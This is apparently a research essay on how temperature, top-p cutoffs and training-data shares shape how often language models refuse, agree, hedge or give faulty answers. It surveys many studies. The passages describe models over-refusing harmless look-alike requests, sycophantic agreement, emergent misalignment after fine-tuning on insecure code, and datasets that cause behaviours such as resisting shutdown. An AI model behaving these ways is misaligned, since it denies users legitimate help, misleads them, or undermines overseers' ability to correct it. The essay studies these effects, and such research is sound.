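The total multiplier is the training multiplier times the sampling multiplier. If a model trained on 70 percent refusals refuses 97 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, the total multiplier is about 4, but training contributed only a factor of about 2, and the temperature contributed the other factor of 2.

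Raising the temperature moves the probabilities in a single choice toward an even split but never past it, so no temperature can raise a rate of 40 percent to 70. The temperature needed may also be unavailable. GPT-4o's scores in the 70/30 test would have required a temperature of about 17, far above the range that services offer.

A low temperature can even reduce the number of refusals across a set of requests. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of refusing each request in one half of the set and a 45 percent chance in the other, for an average of 70 percent. At temperature 0, it refuses every request in the first half and none in the second, so its overall refusal rate falls to 50 percent.

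### Cutoffs that delete an option

Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the refusing token has a probability of 70% and the complying token has 30%, a cutoff of 0.6 keeps only the refusing token, so the model refuses every time.

When two tokens split 70/30, any top-p cutoff up to 0.7 removes the less likely one and raises the rate from 70 to 100 percent. Above 0.7, both tokens remain and the rate stays at 70 percent. A cutoff of 0.9, a common choice, doesn't change a 70/30 split, but it removes the minority option from a 95/5 split. Temperature can also change which options top-p removes. A temperature of 0.5 raises 70 percent to 84.5 percent, so a cutoff of 0.8, which would otherwise have no effect, removes the 30 percent option.

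Top-k and min-p filter tokens in a similar way. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

### How a minority behavior can become universal

Most behaviors can begin with more than one token. Refusals tend to use a few stock openings, while answers can begin in many ways. Suppose a model gives the opening "Sorry", which always leads to a refusal, a probability of 40 percent and splits the other 60 percent evenly among 30 openings that lead to answers. Answering is more likely overall, but each answer opening has a probability of only 2 percent, so "Sorry" is by far the most likely first token.

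A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities. "Sorry" gets a weight of 0.16, and the 30 other openings together get 30 × 0.0004, or 0.012. The refusal rate is 0.16/0.172, or 93 percent. The table compares this model with one that also refuses 40 percent of the time but begins all its answers with the same token.

| Temperature | Refusals, answers with 30 openings | Refusals, answers with one opening |
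|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

If r and c are the trained probabilities of refusing and complying, and compliance has n equally likely openings, then

log-odds of refusing = (1/T) ln(r/c) + (1/T − 1) ln n.

The first term stretches the trained log-odds, as it does for a single choice. The second shifts them toward refusing by an amount that doesn't depend on the trained rate. With 30 openings and a temperature of 0.5, the shift is 3.4, enough to outweigh the stretch away from refusing.

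At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), a model always opens with "Sorry" if that is more likely than any other single opening. With 30 other equally likely openings, "Sorry" needs a probability above 3.2 percent. A model could therefore copy a 5 percent refusal rate exactly and still refuse every request at temperature 0. At temperature 0.5, the same model would refuse only about 8 percent of the time, so a test at moderate temperatures might not reveal the problem.

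Cutoffs change the rate in the same direction because they discard the rarest openings first. In the 40 percent example, a top-p cutoff of 0.6 keeps "Sorry" and ten of the 30 other openings, which raises the refusal rate to 67 percent.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying problem in multiple-choice tests. Different strings for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability, so the most likely string may not express the most likely answer.

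*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows how extreme this can become for whole responses. Suppose a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead of a good one. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a perfectly trained model's most likely output is still good as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But if a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, one bad example in a trillion is more than enough to make a bad output the most likely one, even though sampling at temperature 1 would almost never produce it.

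They also searched for the single most likely response in real models. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, that response was empty on 70.7 percent of prompts. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on full responses, it was empty on 16 percent, mostly on open-ended questions. Rates at temperature 0 differ from these because greedy decoding picks one token at a time and can miss the most likely whole response. It is more likely to find that response when the first token determines the behavior, as it often does with refusals.

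### Early and late differences in wording

Temperature is applied to each token separately, so at a low temperature, varied wording makes a behavior rarer only if the wording varies at the token that decides between the behaviors. If all the compliant answers open with "Sure" and differ only later, the right-hand column of the table applies, and a low temperature eliminates refusals instead.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that low-temperature sampling is not equivalent to sharpening whole responses. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token and then raises the sum to a power, whereas sharpening whole responses raises each response's probability to that power before adding. In the example, squaring the probabilities of whole responses would give 93 percent refusals no matter where the answers diverge, provided that each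 behavior has the same number of complete wordings as before. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with an uncertain token have a probability of 0.308 at a temperature of 0.5, but 0.213 when whole answers are sharpened.

Whole-response sharpening is rare because it requires summing over every possible response. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that even approximate methods fail to sample accurately with realistic amounts of compute.

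Lowering the temperature can remove a behavior that most replies show, if the behavior can enter at any sentence but is unlikely at each one. In the earlier example, a model has a 10 percent chance of adding a caveat to each of ten sentences, so 65 percent of its replies hedge. If one token decides each caveat, a lower temperature makes the model more likely to choose the more probable option, which is to leave the caveat out. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the chance per sentence to 4.2 percent, and only 35 percent of replies then contain a caveat. At 0.5 the figure is 12 percent, and at temperature 0 the model never hedges.

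### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Suppressing unlikely choices is useful when most of them are mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of human chess games from the website Lichess. They limited each model's training games to players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500 on the Glicko-2 scale. They estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

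At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. They surpassed the best players in their data only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best players in its data, even at low temperatures.

A model that matches data from equally represented players gives each move the average of the probabilities those players give it. Sampled at temperature 1, its result is the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's. A low temperature favors the moves with the highest average probability, which works something like a majority vote.

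Greedy decoding can outperform the players a model learned from, but the gain depends on the players making different mistakes. Suppose two players each find the right move 40 percent of the time and otherwise make a favorite blunder. If their blunders differ, a model that matches their average gives the right move a probability of 40 percent and each blunder 30 percent, so greedy decoding always plays the right move. If they share the same blunder, it has a probability of 60 percent, and greedy decoding always plays it.

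Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the 1500 model failed. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the moves in its data were less varied than those in the weaker groups' data. This is plausible, but such positions come mostly from the start of the game, and the researchers did not vary diversity separately from playing strength.

The moves also improved at low temperature. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move 22.6 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6 percent at 0.001. Its estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Part of the higher rating may instead come from fewer forfeits, because a model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, and low temperatures make garbled output rarer.

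This may not apply to refusals, even where the minority responses are mistakes. The vote is among tokens rather than behaviors, so if there are 30 ways of answering and only one way of refusing, the refusal can win even when the model is more likely to answer than to refuse.

### What sampling settings can't repair

If training sharpened a single 70/30 choice to 99/1, a temperature of 5.4 would restore the original split. But the temperature applies to every token in the reply. Suppose the right token at one point has a probability of 99.9 percent, and 100,000 wrong ones share the remaining 0.1 percent equally. The right token's probability falls to 68 percent at a temperature of 1.5 and to 9 percent at 2. Real distributions are less even, but the text would become incoherent long before the temperature was high enough to restore the refusal rate.

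Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this conflict between variety and validity in 14 models. They distinguish two faults in a model's probabilities:

- Order miscalibration means that the model ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones. Any cutoff then has to drop good options or admit bad ones.
- Shape miscalibration means that the model concentrates too much probability on a few valid tokens and leaves the others in a long tail. Raising the temperature moves probability into the tail, but much of it goes to invalid tokens.

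In a test of how well models rank candidate tokens, Qwen3.5-35B wrote very short stories beginning with "In", each time with a different token forced to come next, and a judge model graded the results. The 208th-ranked token produced the misspelling "Ineeded", while the 507th produced a good story beginning with "Inebriated". Any cutoff that keeps the 507th token also keeps the 208th. Good continuations appeared even beyond rank 42,000. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

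For the first two tokens of each story or other text, they then restricted a sampler to tokens that the judge had found valid. The responses differed more in meaning, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for top-p. The scores varied by 0.12 to 0.15 around these averages, so the advantage may not hold for every task. The judge's labels are also imperfect, as it agreed with human graders about 81 percent of the time.

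When asked to name a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, so the only fault was in the shape of its probability distribution. A filter given the number of valid tokens at each step could produce only valid answers, spread evenly over the states. Top-k, top-p and min-p fell short at every setting because none of their fixed thresholds kept the right number of tokens at every step. When the models had to produce random numbers with a limited sum, even the filter given the number of valid tokens failed, which suggests that the ranking also contained errors.

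Small losses accumulate over a response. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealized model that ranks valid tokens above invalid ones, with each token less likely than the one above it by a constant factor. As the required validity rate approaches 100 percent, the share of valid responses that the model effectively uses falls by at least half at every step with a real choice. After ten such steps, the model effectively uses less than a thousandth of them.

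Their standard is an even spread over all valid responses, not the frequencies in any training data, so a model that reproduced a corpus that mentions California more often than Wyoming would fail. The results are good evidence about the limits of temperature and cutoffs, but they don't show that training made the models sharper than their data.

A developer can avoid some of this by separating the decision to refuse from the wording. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, did this to get varied text without losing refusals. Their program generates a few tokens greedily. If these begin a refusal, it returns the greedy refusal, and otherwise it starts again at a high temperature. By comparison, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 2 preserved between 84 and 98 percent of the refusals that seven models gave under greedy decoding. The method keeps these refusals well,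 but it doesn't preserve the rate at which a model refuses when sampled. In the example with 30 openings, it would raise the chance of refusing from 40 percent to 100 percent.

### Measuring the rate in the weights

A refusal rate is hard to interpret without the sampling settings that produced it. A refusal rate of 93 percent at a temperature of 0.5 implies a trained probability of 78 percent if one token decides between two options, but 40 percent if compliance has 30 possible openings. A report of a behavior rate should therefore include the temperature, any cutoff, and the order in which the program applies them.

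When token probabilities are available, reading them is better than trying to correct for the sampling settings afterward. A researcher can add up the probabilities of all the openings that lead to refusals, following an ambiguous opening such as "I" for another token or two. For behaviors that appear later in a response, sampling at temperature 1 without a cutoff is the closest substitute.

Temperature 0 gives repeatable results, but it can't recover the trained probability. In a choice between two tokens, greedy decoding always picks the more likely one, whether its probability is 51 percent or 99. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, which is sensible for finding the label a model usually gets at a given setting. He found that a single response from Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the label from repeated sampling 98.7 percent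 of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

Some commercial models allow neither approach. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request changes temperature, top-p or top-k from its default, as Opus 4.7 did. Users on OpenAI's developer forum report similar limits. One thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not support token probabilities. Another, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings, except GPT-5.2 with reasoning off.

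Reasoning would complicate the measurement even with full access. The probabilities at the start of the final answer depend on the preceding reasoning, which may already have determined whether the model refuses. A researcher would have to average over many samples of the reasoning to estimate how likely the model was to refuse before it started reasoning.

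## What studies of refusing, agreeing and hedging show

An experiment on behavior rates has to set how often a behavior appears in the training data, then measure how often the trained model shows it on the same kind of prompt. Studies of refusal rarely do both. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven shares of "I don't know" responses in training a banking assistant but reports the resulting rate for only one. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) measures refusal in models that answer questions about images, but its description of the 10,000 training examples doesn't say what share were refusals. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) uses very small models and keeps the share fixed at 90 percent. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the share at 20 percent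 and changes the wording of the refusals.

| Study | Refusals in training data | Method | Test prompts | Sampling | Refusal rate afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katerenchuk and colleagues | 18% | SFT in two stages | 258 banking questions, some unanswerable | Not reported | 12% |
| Suresh and colleagues | Not given | SFT | 900 unanswerable questions about images | Same for all versions of a model | 88–95% |
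| Suresh and colleagues | Not given | DPO | The same 900 questions | Same for all versions of a model | 31–89% |
| Bruijns and colleagues | 90% | SFT | Two copying tasks, half each | One-token answers | High on one task, low or substantial on the other |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | SFT | Harmful requests | Temperature 0 | 98% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | SFT | Harmless requests that look harmful | Temperature 0 | 59–61%, including partial refusals |

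*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 5 percent of refusals in the training data was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. Every toxic prompt in such data comes with a refusal, so the 95 percent rate should be compared with 100 percent, and it falls slightly short of matching. Comparing it with 5 percent gives a log-odds multiplier of −1, as if training had reversed the behavior. That multiplier is misleading because the test prompts are a different mix from the training prompts.

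### A banking assistant that says "I don't know"

The model in the banking study answers customers' questions from retrieved documents. In 17,795 of its 98,648 training examples (18 percent), the documents cover the right topic but lack the answer, and the correct response is "I don't know". Katerenchuk and colleagues report 22 percent, which is the ratio of these examples to all the others. The fine-tuned model answered "I don't know" to 12.0 percent of the test questions, compared with 4.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B, the model it was trained from, and 20.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

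At face value, a rate of 12 percent after training on data with a rate of 18 percent is mild sharpening. The model's rate is further below 50 percent than the data's, and its log-odds are about 1.3 times the data's.

The correctness of the refusals suggests instead that the two-stage model's low refusal rate comes largely from failing to identify which questions call for "I don't know". When Katerenchuk and colleagues compared ways of ordering the training data, a model trained on everything at once refused 46.5 percent of the 258 test questions. Of those refusals, 39 percent were correct, so at least 47 questions must have been unanswerable. The model trained in two stages refused about 34 questions, about 19 of them correctly. It therefore missed at least 28 unanswerable questions and refused about 15 that it could have answered.

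Both versions used the same data, but the one trained on everything at once refused 3.5 times as often as the other. Its answer-quality score was also lower, at 3.28 out of 10 compared with 5.91, so the extra refusals may be part of a general breakdown. For the version trained in stages, the share of "I don't know" examples in the training data is ambiguous, because they all came in the second stage, where they made up 46 percent of the data.

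In the trials with shares from 10 to 30 percent, 22 percent (by the study's own count) gave the best balance. Above 26 percent, the model left many more answerable questions unanswered. This could be sharpening, or the model could be increasingly confusing answerable and unanswerable questions. Telling which would require the refusal rates for each kind of question at each share.

### Questions that an image can't answer

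Suresh and colleagues tested three models on questions whose answers are not in the accompanying image. The table shows how often each model refused when the prompt said nothing about refusing.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% |

SFT moved every model further than DPO did, the opposite of what we would expect if preference training always pushed harder toward extremes. But this isn't evidence that SFT sharpens the frequencies in its training data. If all the training responses to unanswerable questions were refusals, a model that matched them would refuse every time, and these models refuse 5 to 12 percentage points less often than that.

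The DPO results are harder to explain with the formula for DPO's optimum. Under that formula, training with the same preference data and beta should multiply each model's odds of refusing by roughly the same factor. The actual factors were about 4 for the smallest model, 1.2 for InternVL3-8B and 15 for Qwen. The runs may have stopped at different distances from the optimum, or the models may have generalized differently to new questions.

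After SFT, up to 31 percent of the smallest model's responses combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. The models had not learned to refuse everything. No version of any model refused when asked to describe any of 176 images, and accuracy on MMMU, a general test of multimodal ability, changed by about 2 points at most. But a request for a description is easy to tell apart from a specific question, so the description requests don't measure how often the models refuse answerable questions that resemble unanswerable ones.

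### Refusing harmless requests

Kim and Kim studied that harder distinction. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses, then tested them on harmful requests and on harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about blowing up a balloon. Safety examples were always 20 percent of the training data, and only the form of the safe responses changed. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two test sets of each kind.

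| Safe responses in the training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Stock refusal alone | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Reason, with the refusal at the end | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| Reason alone | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reason alone, naming the requested action | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

With the share held at 20 percent, the proportion of look-alikes that the model failed to answer properly ranged from 20 to 61 percent. Neither matching nor sharpening that share can produce such a range. The model had trouble telling which prompts called for a refusal, and stock phrases made this harder. Kim and Kim argue that the model learns to associate a formulaic opening with surface features of harmful prompts, such as the word "shoot", while a reason that names the requested action forces the model to rely on what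 the user wants.

Part of the effect may come from decoding, because the researchers sampled at temperature 0, which favors behaviors that begin with a stock phrase. Repeating the test at temperature 1 would show how much of the improvement comes from the weights.

Bruijns and colleagues traced a similar confusion to pretraining. Their two-layer models learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, inferring which from four examples in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on data in which 90 percent of examples paired one task with a refusal symbol and 10 percent paired the other task with normal answers. A model that could not tell the tasks apart would minimize its loss by refusing 90 percent of prompts from both, whereas one that distinguished them perfectly would refuse every prompt from the first task and none from the second, or half of an evenly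 mixed test set.

With the same 90 percent share, refusal rates on the task that the models should have kept differed considerably depending on the order of pretraining. Models that first saw mostly one task, with the mix gradually becoming even, rarely refused the task they were supposed to keep. Models pretrained on an even mix throughout refused it much more often, especially early in fine-tuning. The effect of disabling the second attention layer helps explain the difference. In the models with uneven pretraining, this cut accuracy on one task to 2 percent but left accuracy on the other at 99 percent, so the two tasks relied on different parts of the network. In the others, accuracy on both tasks fell to about half, and a change that suppressed one task tended to affect the other. These are toy models, and only 22 of the 100 evenly pretrained ones learned both tasks well enough for the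 comparison.

Removing compliant examples altogether makes the confusion worse. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) includes models trained only on about 700 refusals of harmful requests. These models passed safety tests that contained only harmful prompts, but the paper describes them as unusable because they also refused benign ones.

A few counterexamples can shift behavior substantially in the other direction. In *Just Enough Shifts* (2025), including 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the training data, instead of 10, raised average compliance with such requests only from 89.65 to 90.54 percent. That method adjusts a model's internal representations, so plain SFT might need more examples.

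Refusal rates can also change when the training data has nothing to do with refusing. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data made chat models comply with harmful requests more often, by a median of 15 to 22 points for three common datasets. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A difference of a few points between two single runs, such as the banking assistant's 12.0 and 13.2 percent, could easily be due to chance.

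### Agreement, without a known training share

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and adopt their views, offers less direct evidence. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open model families through their training stages. They did not vary or count the agreeing responses in the training data, so their results show when agreement appears but not whether its frequency matches the share of agreeing responses in the data. The table covers one of their three benchmarks, in which a user describes personal beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is how often the model sides with the user.

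| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Most of the increase on this benchmark had usually occurred by the end of SFT. Across all three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase in the table was OLMo 3's gain of almost 12 points after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training usually changed agreement only slightly in these models, although in theory it can turn a majority into near-unanimity.

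To find out where the agreement came from, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each training dataset activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT data. But the scores are average activations, not counts of agreeing responses, so comparing them with a rate of 80 or 92 percent can't show whether SFT reproduced or exaggerated the frequency of agreement in its data.

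*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the rate at which models change their answers depends on both how far a user's claim shifts them and how confident they were in their original answer. Suppose a claim lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 1. A model that gave that answer a probability of 60 percent drops to 36 percent and switches, while one that started at 90 percent drops to 77 percent and doesn't. The second model looks less sycophantic by this measure, although the claim lowered the log-odds equally in both.

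Training a model for another trait can also make it agree with users more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had 3,667 chat responses rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them. When users stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. Errors also rose by about 7 points on questions without a stated belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points are specific to agreeing with the user. Fine-tuning in general is unlikely to be the cause, because two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better. If the rewriting did preserve the content, training for warmth increased false agreement in the output even though its share of the data hardly changed.

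There is less evidence about hedging than about refusing or agreeing. Katerenchuk and colleagues counted explicit statements such as "I don't know" and acknowledge that they may have missed softer expressions of doubt. Suresh and colleagues classified hedged answers as attempts to answer. The results of either study would change little if a model began to qualify every answer, and neither study measured how many training responses contained hedging.

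### How faulty answers spread

Experiments with wrong answers come closer to a dose-response test, because researchers can easily set the share of wrong answers in the training data. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with 10 to 90 percent of each set incorrect. They tested each model at temperature 0 on 100 new questions from the same field. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated poor or dangerous after training with obvious errors.

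| Incorrect training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |

According to the abstract, performance degrades dramatically when 10 to 25 percent of the data is incorrect. But in these results, the models gave few bad answers until half the data was incorrect, and even then only 8 to 10 percent of their answers were bad. GPT-4o's existing knowledge may have shifted the models toward correct answers, or the judge may have rated some incorrect answers acceptable.

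Testing several shares of incorrect data makes it possible to distinguish such a shift from stretching. As the share rises from 50 to 90 percent, the log-odds in the data rise by 2.2. The models' log-odds of a bad answer rose by the same amount in code, but by 3.5 in health, 3.9 in finance and 4.6 in law, which is 1.6 to 2.1 times the rise in the data. This looks more like sharpening than any of the refusal results do. But greedy decoding stretches choices by itself, so the experiment can't show that the stretching happened in training.

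Fine-tuning on bad answers in one field can also cause malicious or dangerous replies to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect of increasing the share of bad answers looked more like a threshold here. The finance models of Ouyang and colleagues gave no such replies when up to 50 percent of the training answers were obviously wrong, but the rate was 9.5 percent when 75 percent were wrong and 22.5 percent when 90 percent were. Their code models gave none at any share. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that misalignment appeared at 25 percent for subtly wrong health advice and at 75 percent for insecure code.

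The rate of misaligned replies can seem to jump at a threshold even when the model changes gradually. Wang and colleagues also tracked an internal feature that responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and it became noticeably more active at 5 percent faulty data, when the misalignment score was still zero. A gradual change in log-odds would produce this pattern. Suppose the log-odds of a malicious reply start at −8 and rise by 2 for every 25 points of faulty data. The rate is then 0.03 percent with clean data, 0.2 percent at 25, 1.8 percent at 50, 12 percent at 75 and 50 percent when all the data is faulty. A test with a few hundred responses would probably show no malicious replies at first and then a sudden rise.

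The threshold also depends on what the faulty data is mixed with. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and sampled the models at temperature 1. On general questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4 percent in GPT-4o and 2.1 percent in GPT-4.1, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but told the models to format the answer as a Python string.

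| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, with the coding instruction | GPT-4.1, with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

With the coding cue, more than four times as much insecure code raised GPT-4o's rate by less than 3 points. Most of the effect was already present at 20 percent insecure code, so the rate neither rose in proportion to the share nor jumped only at a high share. This makes sense if the models learned separate behavior for code and chat. All the code examples were insecure in every mixture, so adding chat examples barely weakened the effect on code-like prompts. Wang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues instead mixed right and wrong answers within one field, which lowers the share of wrong answers for that kind of prompt.

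The averages also hide differences between questions. On some questions, Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then declined, or appeared abruptly. Extra training runs confirmed that these patterns were not noise.

Other studies confirm that the share of harmful examples in the training data poorly predicts misalignment without details of those examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the topic of the bad advice affected misalignment far more than mixing in unrelated chat did. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5 percent of the harmful examples led to misalignment of up to 60 percent, while another selection of the same size led to 20 percent.

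### Predicting behavior from a dataset

A behavior can become common even when the fine-tuning data contains no examples of it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, first trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two traits. One character, for example, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then fine-tuned the models on only one trait, such as the duck's style without anything about friendships, and the other trait appeared in 23 to 93 percent of responses. Without the earlier documents, the same fine-tuning never brought out the other trait.

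Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people and models can predict such effects. They used an automated search to find small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in other situations. For example, a model trained on one dataset of everyday questions and answers apologized repeatedly when criticized. The team then showed machine-learning researchers 64 of the datasets and asked which of eight behaviors each would cause.

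| Predictor | Named any behavior the dataset causes | Named the behavior it was designed to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 percent, partly because when it missed the intended behavior it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets cause. Giving that answer every time would have roughly matched the researchers' score. The model's 57 percent on the intended behavior is better evidence of skill. The search selected for datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, so both people and models might do better on ordinary training data.
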